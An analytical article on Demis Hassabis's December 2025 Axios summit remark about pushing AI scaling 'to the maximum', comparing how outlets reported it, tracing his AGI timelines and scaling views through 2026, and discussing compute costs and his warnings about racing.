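# Demis Hassabis at the December 2025 Axios AI+ Summit: "push scaling to the maximum" on the way to AGI

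## What did Hassabis say, and how was it reported?

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought the company in 2014. Now called Google DeepMind, it builds the Gemini models, which compete with OpenAI's ChatGPT. On Thursday 4 December 2025, Hassabis spoke for about 29 minutes with Mike Allen, a co-founder of the news site Axios, at the Axios AI+ Summit in San Francisco. He said that we must push the scaling of current AI systems "to the maximum" on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), but that he did not expect scaling to be enough. Much of the coverage omitted or misstated this doubt.

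Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind at the time of the interview. Since August 2026 he has been its Chair and the Chief Scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. Google had released Gemini 3 a few weeks before the interview, and according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), the recent leaps in Gemini had prompted a "code red" at OpenAI.

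### The terms

AGI has no agreed definition, and the meaning of the rest of the interview depends on which one is used. Axios described it to readers as AI that can match or outdo humans. Hassabis uses a demanding definition. According to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, an AI vendor's summary of the interview, he wants a system to have "all the cognitive capabilities we have", including invention and creativity. By that standard, a model that solved every problem people gave it would still fall short if it could not come up with a new scientific theory or form of art. Someone with a less demanding definition could agree with Hassabis on every technical fact and still think AGI is nearer than he does, or that scaling alone will achieve it.

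Scaling means improving AI models by using more computing power, more data and larger models. Companies are willing to spend so heavily on it partly because of scaling laws, which are formulas for estimating a large model's error before paying to train it. To find one, researchers train a series of fairly small models, record how the error falls as the models and their training data grow, and fit a formula to the results. For a language model, the error is roughly how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Researchers can't use the formula alone to determine whether a lower error will bring abilities such as planning and running a year-long project.

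Hassabis used "breakthrough" in this interview to mean a big advance. He gave two examples, neither of which came from simply making an existing system larger. One was the Transformer, the neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all of today's large language models use. The other was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by combining neural networks with a search through possible moves.

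### The two halves of the answer

The Hans India's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Backs Maximum AI Scaling in the Race to AGI* gives the full wording on scaling. "The scaling of the current systems, we must push that to the maximum," Hassabis told Allen. His reason was that scaling will, at the least, be "a key component of the final AGI system", and he said it "could be the entirety of the AGI system".

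Hassabis's recommendation to push scaling rests on his more modest claim, that scaling will be a key component of AGI. If that is right, there is a case for pushing it whether or not it turns out to be everything. He also said scaling "could" be the "entirety" of an AGI system, but did not say how likely he thought that was.

In the other half of his answer, which Axios quoted at length, Hassabis guessed "from my vantage point now" that AGI would take one or two more big breakthroughs. He told Allen that innovation happens all the time, "even including in scaling our existing techniques", but that he meant breakthroughs on the level of the Transformer or AlphaGo. He suspected that people looking back after AGI arrives would find that "one or two of those things were still required, in addition to scaling".

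In his aside about everyday innovation, Hassabis counts the steady engineering invention needed to make larger models work as part of scaling, along with buying chips (he made the same point in an interview at Davos a few weeks later, which CMSWire carries). Even with that broad definition, he guessed that something else would be missing, so his doubt about pure scaling is stronger than if he had meant only "more of the same hardware".

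The two halves of the statement don't conflict, though people understandably thought they did. Saying "It could be the entirety" commits Hassabis to a chance above zero that scaling alone reaches AGI. Saying "I suspect" that one or two breakthroughs will prove necessary commits him, on the ordinary meaning of "suspect", to a chance below one half. A 5% chance would fit both statements, and so would a 40% chance. Those are rather different views, and he gave no number to show which is closer to his.

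Hassabis said of AGI, "We're definitely not there now," but Axios also reports that he called it "quite close", perhaps 5 to 10 years away. Counted from the interview, that means between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. A laboratory can plan a larger training run and use a scaling law to estimate how well the model will do, but nobody has a formula for predicting when the next discovery as big as the Transformer will come. If Hassabis is right that AGI needs one or two such discoveries, his estimate has to include the time it takes to make them, and that part is a judgement about research luck.

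What would the breakthroughs be for? TeamDay reports that Hassabis described current models as "jagged intelligences", at the level of a PhD in some areas and flawed in others. AGI would have to be consistent across the board. He also named abilities that, in TeamDay's words, "don't exist yet":

- continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training has ended;
- online learning, a close relative, in which a system updates itself on each new piece of information as it arrives instead of waiting for the next round of training;
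- long-term planning, which means holding on to a goal and working towards it through many steps.

TeamDay's summary puts the missing abilities next to the missing breakthroughs without matching them up. Hassabis might think that each ability needs its own breakthrough, with one for learning and another for planning. He could just as well think that scaling will supply some of these abilities and a new idea the rest.

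TeamDay puts the phrase "one or two more transformer-level breakthroughs" in quotation marks as Hassabis's, but in the longer quotation in Axios those words are spread over two clauses, and the comparison includes AlphaGo as well as the Transformer. The meaning is the same, so TeamDay's quotation marks probably indicate a close paraphrase, both here and around "jagged intelligences" and the definition of AGI.

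The summary is still useful because it covers parts of the interview that the news reports left out, including one that helps explain the tone of the scaling remark. Allen asked about the period around 2017 and 2018, when the field was turning towards large language models. Hassabis said he had been agnostic about the route. DeepMind was working in parallel on language models such as Chinchilla and Sparrow, systems in the style of AlphaZero (a successor to AlphaGo that learned entirely by playing against itself), and designs that drew on neuroscience. When scaling began to show results, the company moved resources to it. A true scientist, he told Allen, "can't get too dogmatic about some idea you have". On this account, he is enthusiastic about scaling because he has seen it work, so he would have reason to drop it or add to it if it stopped working. That is consistent with his scaling remark,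 in which he didn't claim that scaling must be the whole answer.

### How the reports divided it

Scaling took up only a small part of the conversation. Hassabis also discussed catastrophic risk, calling the chance of disaster "non-zero" and precise percentages "nonsense". He said Chinese laboratories were months behind, not years. He thought AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, would be close to handling whole tasks within a year. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts three major AI trends for 2026* led with better multimodal models (models that handle images and video as well as text), interactive video worlds and more reliable agents. Its opening example was a scene from the film *Fight Club* in which a character takes off a ring, which Gemini interpreted as a symbol of leaving everyday life behind.

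Axios ran the interview at least three times. Its headline on the day was *"Transformative" AGI is on the horizon, DeepMind's Hassabis says* (2025), and the photo caption dated the summit to 4 November, a month too early. The longer report opened with the approach of AGI and a general warning about its risks. It then paraphrased Hassabis as thinking that large language models need to scale up "at a minimum", added in its own voice that even this may not be enough, and quoted the guess about breakthroughs. The main example of the risks came later in the report. It was cyberattacks on energy and water systems, which Hassabis thought were "probably almost already happening now".

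That is a fair account of what he expected, but it omits his view that scaling could turn out to be the entire system. The newsletter sent the next morning, 5 December, by Ben Berkowitz, Axios's managing editor for business, mentioned the cyberattacks and the estimate that AGI was 5 to 10 years away (Axios, 2025). It left out both scaling and the breakthroughs, so readers didn't learn how AGI might come.

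Business Insider instead used the scaling line as its headline. In the article, it reported Hassabis as saying that scaling alone will likely reach AGI, but that he suspected one or two other breakthroughs would also be needed.

This sentence cannot be right as it stands, because AGI cannot both come from scaling alone and need the breakthroughs. The word "likely" doesn't help, because Hassabis would have to think the p above was both more than one half (scaling alone will likely do it) and less than one half (he suspects that it won't). The contradiction seems to come from treating his statement that scaling *could be* the entirety of the system as a prediction that it likely will be.

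Hassabis's quoted remarks don't support either of two readings that would make the sentence accurate. The first is that "scaling" includes the breakthroughs. Hassabis does count some innovation as part of scaling, but he described advances of the Transformer's size as coming "in addition to scaling". The second is that scaled-up models will find the missing breakthroughs on their own, so that scaling still leads to AGI. That view is coherent, and some people hold it, but Hassabis doesn't express it in any of the lines that Axios or The Hans India quoted from the interview. He said that scaling is at least a key component, that it might be everything, and that he guesses it won't be.

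Later coverage picked up one half of his remarks or the other. The Hans India reports in its headline that Hassabis is "backing" maximum scaling, which is accurate but incomplete. Further down, it mentions that pure scaling may not be enough and that "one or two" key innovations will likely still be necessary. But it leaves out his comparison with the Transformer and AlphaGo, which showed the audience how much was missing. Without that comparison, "key innovations" could mean advances that any large laboratory might make in a few good months. The article also credits him with the belief that scaling laws may be the most reliable path to AGI, but none of its quotations from him contains that ranking. He said "we must push", which might mean Google DeepMind or everybody, but The Hans India reports it as a call to the whole industry.

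It then contrasts him with Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and a well-known critic of scaling, as if the field had two camps, one for scaling and one for rethinking how AI systems work. Hassabis fits neither camp well, because he wants as much scaling as possible and also expects to need new ideas.

Other outlets gave nearly the opposite impression. The Chinese technology site 36Kr reported him as saying that bigger models alone will not be enough. The second of TeamDay's eight points from the interview is that scaling alone "probably won't get there", which is the opposite of Business Insider's sentence and much closer to his guess. But TeamDay left out his call to push scaling to the maximum, so someone who relied on its summary might well conclude that Hassabis was lukewarm about scaling, which he plainly wasn't.

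The split is probably due in part to which words each outlet quoted. Axios quoted Hassabis's remarks on breakthroughs in full and paraphrased his remarks on scaling. The Hans India quoted his remarks on scaling in full but only three words, "one or two", of the rest. A writer who relied on either article alone would have had only half of the answer in Hassabis's own words, and writers tend to emphasize the part they can quote well.

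Xony's *Demis Hassabis on AI Scaling*, an undated profile page that looks machine-made, lists among his key quotes "We must push scaling to the absolute maximum", which adds "absolute" and changes his word order. Its commentary is further from what he said. It suggests that algorithmic breakthroughs alone may be insufficient, so the field must turn to sheer scale. In San Francisco, Hassabis guessed that scale would be insufficient and that the field would need one or two breakthroughs.

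## Did the remark depart from what he said before, and has his view moved since?

The summit remark mostly repeated what Hassabis had said before. In May 2025 the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2025), in *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*, asked him on stage at Google's I/O conference whether scale was still the main driver of AI development or now played only a supporting role. Hassabis replied that he had "always been of the opinion you need both" scaling and new ideas. "You need to scale to the maximum the techniques that you know about," he said, and he thought reaching AGI "may require one or two more new breakthroughs".

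More than six months before the San Francisco summit, he had already called for maximum scaling in nearly the same words and given the same count of missing breakthroughs. At the summit he added an explicit statement that scaling could be the entire system. His view has moved somewhat since. By April 2026 he was giving even odds on whether any big idea was missing, and by October he had moved his estimated date for AGI earlier.

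### Before the summit

In 2024 he was more doubtful that scaling alone would produce AGI. He told WIRED early that year that AGI would take "probably several more innovations as well as the maximum scale". He explained his thinking at the time most fully in an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel's *Demis Hassabis* (2024), where he called ever-better large models "clearly a necessary, but probably insufficient component of an AGI system". He thought they lacked planning, and wanted to put a search like AlphaZero's on top of a language model so that the system could look through chains of reasoning for a plan that reaches its goal.

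Patel also asked him about the strong scaling hypothesis, the idea that enough computing power and varied enough data will produce intelligence without much else. Hassabis called it "an empirical question". He said nobody knew whether scaling would hit "an asymptote or a brick wall", so laboratories should push it as hard as they could and find out. He guessed, as "a loose betting", that AGI would also need invention.

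He had some reason not to commit firmly to that bet. He told Patel that five or more years earlier, he would have said AI systems might need another algorithmic breakthrough before they could form concepts and abstractions. Large models then seemed to learn them implicitly without it, though he still thought explicit, "neat" concepts might require one. Scaling had therefore already removed, or at least reduced, the need for one breakthrough he had thought might be necessary, which gave him grounds to say that this could happen again.

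On Fridman's podcast in 2022 (*Demis Hassabis*), Hassabis said that Gato, a DeepMind model that could predict actions as well as words, "can be scaled up massively more" and that DeepMind was in the middle of doing so. He clearly supported scaling, but the remark doesn't show how far he expected it to go.

In January 2025 he was, if anything, slightly cooler on scaling than he would be at the summit. Albergotti (2025), in *Demis Hassabis on what's next after his Nobel Prize*, asked him why people kept insisting that AI progress was flattening out. Hassabis conceded that pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, was "not as straightforwardly scaling as in the early days", partly because real-world data was running short. He still thought the gains were "worth investing in at a massive scale", and he pointed to later stages of training and longer "thinking"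 when a model is used as newer things to scale.

The same week, Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that the models of the time lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency, and the ability to invent their own scientific hypotheses. He asked whether a system could invent Go, as opposed to playing it, and thought those systems were far from being able to.

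By July 2025 he sounded undecided. According to the Marketing AI Institute's summary of his second conversation with Fridman, he said that models were scaling well but that it was unclear whether scaling alone would be enough.

None of these statements rules out what he said at the summit. "Probably insufficient" leaves some chance that large models are enough, and "may require" leaves some chance that AGI needs no breakthrough. In San Francisco he described that remaining chance as something that could happen, which is much easier to put in a headline. He was also slightly firmer about the need for breakthroughs than in May, when he had said that AGI "may" need one or two. Now he suspected that it would. A difference between two verbs in live interviews is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that he had recently come to believe in pure scaling.

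### From "probably insufficient" to "about 50-50"

About seven weeks after the summit, at Davos, Hassabis gave a tidier version of the same answer. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that the only debate in his mind about large foundation models was "are they a key component or the only component". He was sure they were at least a key component. On whether scaling up existing ideas would be enough, he said that "if you were to push me" he would side with those who expect to need one or two more big innovations.

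At Davos he also said the breakthroughs would be "along the lines of" continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows (the material a model can process at one time), and better long-term reasoning and planning. This loosely connected the breakthroughs to the missing abilities. At the summit, according to TeamDay's summary, he had named both without connecting them. He listed four kinds of ability but only one or two breakthroughs, which suggests that he expects a single idea to deliver several of the abilities, or scaling to deliver some of them.

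At Davos, Hassabis told Kantrowitz that DeepMind had never doubted that progress would continue, and that he was "a bit puzzled" that other people had. His puzzlement is somewhat at odds with what he told Albergotti a year earlier, when he explained those doubts well.

The clearest sign that his view has moved is an interview at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator on 29 April 2026, published as *Demis Hassabis*. The host asked how much of the final architecture for AGI already exists, citing large-scale pre-training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (adjusting a model according to people's ratings of its answers) and chain of thought (having the model write out intermediate steps). Hassabis was "pretty sure" that all three would be in the final system. He said AGI would also need continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory and consistency, which were still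 unsolved. Existing techniques might scale up to solve them with incremental innovation, or one or two big ideas might still be missing. He didn't think there were more than two, and he put the odds that there were any at "about 50-50".

At the summit in December and at Davos, Hassabis put the chance that scaling is enough to reach AGI somewhere below one half. In April he put it at about one half. That could be a small change, from 40% for example, or a large one, from as low as 5%, in under five months. The small change seems more likely because he had treated the question as open since at least 2024, and people don't usually describe a 5% chance as an open question, though this is a guess about how he talks.

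When inventing Go came up again later in the Y Combinator conversation, Hassabis said that systems still couldn't do it and that "there's something still missing there". He then seems to have considered the possibility that nothing is missing and that today's systems could do it if a sufficiently brilliant person used them, though the automatic transcript doesn't mark who is speaking. That wouldn't be AGI by his definition, since the person would supply the creativity. Still, in January 2025 he had used the same example only to show what AI lacked.

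The best case that Hassabis reversed his view rests on comparing his earliest and latest statements. In 2024 he said large models were "probably insufficient" and AGI needed "several more innovations". In 2026 he put the odds that AGI needs any big new idea at about 50-50. Someone who read only those statements would conclude that he had moved a good way towards the view that scaling is enough.

Much of that difference may come from a change in what he was talking about. In 2024 he said that large models weren't enough "on their own" and would need planning and search on top. Since then the laboratories have added something similar in "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At I/O in 2025, Kantrowitz asked whether Deep Think, a Gemini feature that runs several lines of reasoning in parallel and checks them against each other, was one of the advances Hassabis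 had been waiting for. He replied, "It's maybe part of one, shall we say?" At Y Combinator he described the thinking modes of all the leading models as aspects of AlphaGo "coming back".

So "the current systems" of 2026 include part of what was missing from the systems of 2024. Hassabis could have kept the same opinion about what AGI requires and still have raised his odds on scaling, because the systems laboratories are scaling now include more of what he thought was needed. This also makes it hard to test whether he reversed his view. Someone would have to ask him whether the large models of early 2024 would have reached AGI through scaling alone, and there's no sign that his answer has changed.

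Hassabis's count of missing advances fell from "several more innovations" in early 2024 to "one or two" breakthroughs by May 2025, but the drop may only reflect the change in wording. He reserves "breakthrough" for something on the scale of the Transformer, and several innovations could easily include only one or two of those. The count was still one or two at I/O, the summit and Davos, and at most one or two at Y Combinator. Over those eleven months he didn't announce that anyone had found one of them, but his confidence that they were needed did change.

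The people who say that he was repeating himself at the summit have the stronger case. He had been calling for maximum scaling and betting that new ideas would be needed since at least 2024, so the record supports his "always" in May 2025 back to that year. His view changed fairly modestly after the summit, from expecting that AGI would need another big idea to not knowing whether it would.

His statements from May 2026 fit with this but don't take it further. Axios wrote in *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that his expectation that AGI could arrive within about four years "reflects growing confidence that the industry has found the right technical path". That is Axios' paraphrase, and the supporting quotation is about AI agents starting to work. He could also be confident in the path and still expect it to require another invention. In a conversation at Stanford around the same time, which McDowell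 (2026) published in June, Hassabis said that the leading laboratories could see "what extra things are needed". He also said that his only scientific surprise of the past 15 years was how well transformers worked for language.

### His dates for AGI

His predicted dates for AGI have shifted more than his view of scaling. In an October 2026 WSJ Magazine profile, he expected AGI in two to three years; the profile put his estimate from earlier that year at three to five. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, relays his comment that "I'm updating nearer and nearer." The trend looks less steady when his 2025 estimates are included. TIME reported that year that he expected AGI in five to ten years, which it called rather pessimistic by the industry's standards. *Timeline for AGI* (2025), a blog's summary of the July 2025 conversation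 with Fridman, has him giving a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

| When | Where | Estimate | In calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Kantrowitz, London | 3 to 5 years | early 2028 to early 2030 |
| May 2025 | Kantrowitz, Google I/O | 5 to 10 years | mid-2030 to mid-2035 |
| July 2025 | Fridman's podcast, in *Timeline for AGI* | 50% chance by 2030 | an even chance by 2030 |
| December 2025 | Axios summit | 5 to 10 years | end of 2030 to end of 2035 |
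| January 2026 | Kantrowitz, Davos | 5 to 10 years | early 2031 to early 2036 |
| April 2026 | Y Combinator | "like 2030" | about 2030 |
| May 2026 | Axios | about 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 to 2030 |
| May 2026 | Stanford, in McDowell | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | WSJ Magazine, in Kanchwala | 2 to 3 years | late 2028 to late 2029 |

His October 2026 window falls entirely within the one he gave in January 2025. In between, he moved the date several years later and then brought it back, so "nearer and nearer" is a fair description of 2026 but not of the full period.

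He gave no reason for the first change in his estimate, from three to five years in January 2025 to five to ten in May. The interviewer was the same, and Hassabis defined AGI in roughly the same way. In January he asked whether a system could have come up with relativity from what Einstein knew at the time, and in May he wanted it to match what Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie had done. So he hadn't obviously made the definition stricter. Perhaps he didn't regard the two ranges as very different.

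Other evidence also suggests that he uses these ranges loosely. In July 2025, after one estimate of five to ten years and before another, he gave even odds of AGI by 2030. Taken literally, that means a 50% chance that AGI arrives before the five-to-ten-year range begins or shortly after. At Davos he said AGI was five to ten years off, but later in the same interview, a longer version of which appears in Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, he said of AI as a transformative technology, "Is it two years or five years? Either way, it's very soon". He may have had something short of full AGI in mind the second time. His Davos definition of AGI was also unusually demanding, because it included physical intelligence, such as an athlete's control of their body, as well as all the mental abilities. Robots good enough to meet that standard could take longer to develop than the mental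 abilities.

The change in early 2026 is therefore smaller than it looks in the table. His central estimate was 2030 both when he gave odds in July 2025 and when he gave a date in April 2026. The ranges he gave shifted substantially, from the early 2030s at the soonest in January to about 2030 in April, but the central estimates are probably a better guide to what he thought, because a 50% chance by a named year is more exact than "five to ten years". 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Shanghai news site known in English as The Paper, covers another April interview, in which he saw a very good chance of AGI within five years and called computing power the biggest bottleneck. That sounds somewhat more confident than even odds by 2030, though it also allows a few extra months.

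October's revision looks more solid. His estimate went from three to five years in May to two to three years in October, which brings the midpoint down by eighteen months, from four years to two and a half. Five months had passed between the two estimates, so the real revision is a little over a year. The starting point of three to five years is also sound. 澎湃新闻 reports him saying at Stanford that AGI was three to five years away, give or take a year, but in McDowell's transcript he said 2030, plus or minus a year. That range is already three to five years, so the Chinese report seems to have counted the margin twice.

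Hassabis's new window for AGI opens in October 2028, a few months before Donald Trump's second term ends. According to TIME, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had predicted that AGI would arrive during that term. Hassabis's dates now overlap with Altman's forecast, which made Hassabis look pessimistic in 2025.

He doesn't seem to have reached this view by loosening his definition of AGI. Kanchwala reports that he still means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. He asked the same question in January 2025, but without the cutoff date. The reports of the profile don't mention athletic robots, so his standard may be slightly lower than it was at Davos.

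Hassabis may have changed his mind because AI progressed faster than he expected. In May he told Axios that people could "see agents really happening now", and that coding agents were already making engineers much more productive, which he called "soft self-improvement". At Stanford he said that several things he had expected to happen later were coming together in 2026. 澎湃新闻 offers a different explanation for October: progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, which raised $2.1 billion in May. But none of the quotes it gives from him make that connection, and a funding round is poor evidence about general intelligence.

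Neither account of the profile quotes him on whether scaling will be enough or how many breakthroughs are missing. Two to three years is not long to find, test and build in an idea as big as the Transformer. So he may now think such an idea probably isn't needed, or he may expect AI-assisted research to find it quickly. His "about 50-50" from April is consistent with either.

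## Why push scaling to the maximum if it may not be enough?

Hassabis told Kantrowitz at Davos that AGI will need large foundation models "no matter what camp you're in", whether or not scaling turns out to be enough. Step by step, his argument for pushing scaling goes like this:

1. Scaled-up versions of today's systems will be either part of AGI or all of it.
2. If they are all of it, scaling is the only work left to do.
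3. If they are part of it, nobody can build AGI without them.
4. So laboratories have to work on scaling in both cases, and they should push it to the maximum while also looking for new ideas.

The first step leaves out the possibility that large language models are a dead end. Hassabis describes this as LeCun's view and rejects it.

Even if he is right about that, it doesn't follow that scaling should be pushed to the maximum. AGI could need a large model without needing the largest one that anybody can build. If the missing piece is continual learning, for example, someone might find a way to add it to a model of today's size, making a model ten times larger unnecessary. Or AGI might need the larger model, but only after someone has found the new design, when chips will probably be cheaper. Hassabis also has to show that more scale keeps helping, and that its costs are small or that AGI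 is worth them.

He has given some reasons to think more scale keeps helping. In 2024 he told Patel that a traditional chess program such as Deep Blue might look at millions of possible moves per decision. AlphaZero looks at tens of thousands of positions, and a human grandmaster at a few hundred. A player with a better model of the game needs less search. So if AGI turns out to be a large model with a planner on top, improving the model reduces the searching the planner has to do, which makes scaling useful even though it isn't sufficient.

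He gave another reason in April 2026, when the podcaster Harry Stebbings asked him about bottlenecks, in an interview transcribed by the site Versolexis. He said "the cloud is our workbench", because researchers have to test a new algorithm at a reasonable scale or it may not hold up in the main system. This is a good argument for buying a lot of chips but a weaker one for using them to train the biggest possible model, since researchers can't run experiments on chips that are being used for the big training run.

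On Google DeepMind's own podcast in December 2025, also transcribed by Versolexis, Hassabis conceded that there were perhaps "diminishing returns", somewhere between exponential growth and none. He still thought the improvements in Gemini 3 were "well worth the investment". Diminishing returns usually mean that at some point the next dollar would be better spent elsewhere, and he hasn't said where that point is.

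Some of the evidence from Google supports spending more on ideas. At I/O in May 2025, Hassabis told Kantrowitz that letting AlphaGo and AlphaZero "think", instead of playing their first idea, improved them by more than 600 Elo points. With a gap that large, the stronger player can expect to score about 97% of the available points. Google co-founder Sergey Brin, also on stage, said that matching this improvement through training alone would have taken about 5,000 times as much of it. He guessed that better algorithms would probably matter more than additional computing power. If one idea can replace that much training, a laboratory that neglected research in order to scale would be making a serious mistake.

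### How to divide the work

Hassabis supports research alongside scaling. He told Patel in 2024 that about half of DeepMind's effort went into scaling and half into inventing the next architectures and algorithms. He gave the same split on the December 2025 podcast. He didn't say whether "effort" meant people, money or computing power, and the split could be very different for each.

Hassabis explained the timing to Kantrowitz in May 2025. He said that while a lab scales the methods it knows, it should also work on what might come six months or a year later, so that an innovation that brings perhaps a tenfold leap arrives in time "to intersect with the scale". The lab would then already have the large models and computing power when the idea is ready.

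With a fixed budget, though, nobody can push both to the maximum, because money spent on one isn't available for the other. An example with invented numbers shows how the best split depends on the chance that scaling is enough. Call that chance p, and let s be the share of the budget that goes to scaling. Assume that the scaling work succeeds with probability √s and the research with probability √(1 − s), so that both have diminishing returns. If scaling is enough, only the scaling work has to succeed. If AGI also needs a breakthrough, both have to. The overall chance of success is then

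p × √s + (1 − p) × √s × √(1 − s).

| Scaling : research | Success if p = 5% | Success if p = 50% | Success if p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 75 : 25 | 45% | 65% | 82% |
| 100 : 0 | 5% | 50% | 90% |

Scaling always deserves at least half of the budget here, because the project fails without it whether or not it is enough. That supports Hassabis, but at even odds that scaling will be enough, which is roughly what he gave in April 2026, the best split puts 75% into scaling and 25% into the alternative. Putting nearly everything into scaling makes sense only if you are nearly certain that it will be enough.

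The result depends heavily on the assumption that a breakthrough would need a bigger model. If it would work on a model of today's size, the money for scaling is wasted whenever AGI needs a breakthrough, and the second half of the formula becomes (1 − p) × √(1 − s). The best share for scaling then falls from 75% to 50% at even odds, and from 52% to less than 1% at p = 5%. How large the component has to be can therefore matter more than whether scaling is enough, and Hassabis doesn't address this in his argument.

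His 50:50 split makes sense under the first assumption if he thinks scaling alone will probably fail. It also suggests that he doesn't mean "to the maximum" literally, but that a laboratory should scale as far as it can while leaving enough resources for research. He told Patel that DeepMind was in "a lucky position" because it could push both scaling and research as hard as possible, which it can do largely because of Alphabet's money.

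### What it costs

Alphabet spent $52.5 billion on capital projects in 2024 and expected to spend $91 billion to $93 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025). In July 2026, Alphabet raised its plan for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion, nearly four times what it spent in 2024. S&P Global (2026) reported that about 60% of this was for servers and that Alphabet expected to spend more in 2027.

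Even Alphabet can't cover this from its current income. In the third quarter of 2026, its capital spending reached a record $51.4 billion, and its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was minus $9.1 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). The spending was 121% of the cash the business brought in (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*), and Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. The company's filing includes $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

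Only part of this spending goes to training larger Gemini models. The same data centres answer users' questions and run other companies' software, and Hassabis said at I/O that user demand was one reason to build more of them. The totals are therefore an upper limit on what his advice costs Alphabet.

The electricity figures need the same caution because they cover all companies and all uses of AI. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, 2026). In November 2026 the agency projected that they would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026).

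Hassabis expects AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. If he is even roughly right, a better chance of reaching it is easily worth a few hundred billion dollars a year. But the impact could also be harmful, so even a slight increase in the chance of AGI going badly would matter far more than the cost of the data centres.

Alphabet also has a commercial reason to want more scaling. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and sells AI services, took in $30.71 billion in the third quarter, 103% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its operating income roughly tripled, to $11.12 billion.

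Hassabis can't have got his view from the success of Gemini 3, because he had told Patel we should "push scaling as hard as we can" well over a year before its release. At the start of 2025, people still thought Google DeepMind was lagging behind OpenAI. He could still have had a commercial motive, since Google had owned his company for a decade by 2024. His view that AGI will probably need both scale and invention also suits Google, which designs its own AI chips and employs many researchers. On the December podcast he said he likes it "when the terrain gets harder", because then engineering alone isn't enough. He may still be right, but these interests are a reason to want an argument for "maximum" that doesn't rest on his judgement.

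### The conflict with his warnings about racing

In an interview at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Hassabis warned that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe. Axios carried the interview in *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*. He said rules would work only if most nations agreed to them, and he said "Just look at climate" to explain why he wasn't hopeful.

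At Stanford in May 2026, Hassabis described two races, one between companies and one between countries, chiefly the United States and China. In McDowell's transcript, he calls the situation a prisoners' dilemma. Every lab would rather they all took care than that none did. But whatever the others do, a lab that spends less time on safety releases its product sooner. So each has a reason to hurry, and the result is a "race to the bottom" that none wanted.

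Hassabis said he would have preferred to build AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, with the best researchers checking each other's work. AGI might have arrived ten years later, but in the meantime researchers would have turned parts of the technology into specialized systems like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, and used them to cure diseases. This weakens the case for maximum speed, because by his own account many of the benefits could come before AGI.

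Hassabis discussed slowing down at Davos in January 2026, on a panel with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said that "a slightly slower pace" might be good, so that society could get this right, but that it "would require some coordination". Amodei also wished for more time. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told him "you could just slow down", Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. He said that if the United States stopped selling them chips, only the competition between him and Hassabis would remain, and he was "very confident" that they could work that out.

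At the end Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope AGI takes a little longer. Hassabis agreed: "I think that would be better for the world." She replied, "Well, you guys could do something about that," and closed the session.

That reply is partly fair. Two people who run leading laboratories had said that slower would be better, and neither offered to go first. A laboratory that slowed down alone would probably fall behind and lose some influence over the others. But only a few companies would have to agree. In April Hassabis told Stebbings that the three or four leading laboratories were starting to pull away from the rest. But he also said that open-source developers usually take about six months to reproduce the leaders' ideas, so an agreement among the leaders alone might gain months rather than the ten extra years of his CERN plan.

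Whether he contradicts himself depends on whom he meant by "we" in "we must push that to the maximum". If he meant Google DeepMind, his position is consistent, because he would like everyone to go slower but thinks his company has to keep up as long as they don't. If he meant the whole field, he was recommending what he calls a race to the bottom. He said it to an industry audience without adding that he would prefer a slower pace, and some of them will have thought he meant the whole field, as The Hans India did.

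In July 2026, Hassabis proposed his own remedy in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wrote that the risks are manageable if people give themselves "the time and space" to get this step right, but that they currently aren't doing so. He called for an American standards body, modelled on the one that oversees stockbrokers, to which laboratories would submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he wanted it to start work before the end of the year and said that the heads of the other major laboratories broadly agreed.

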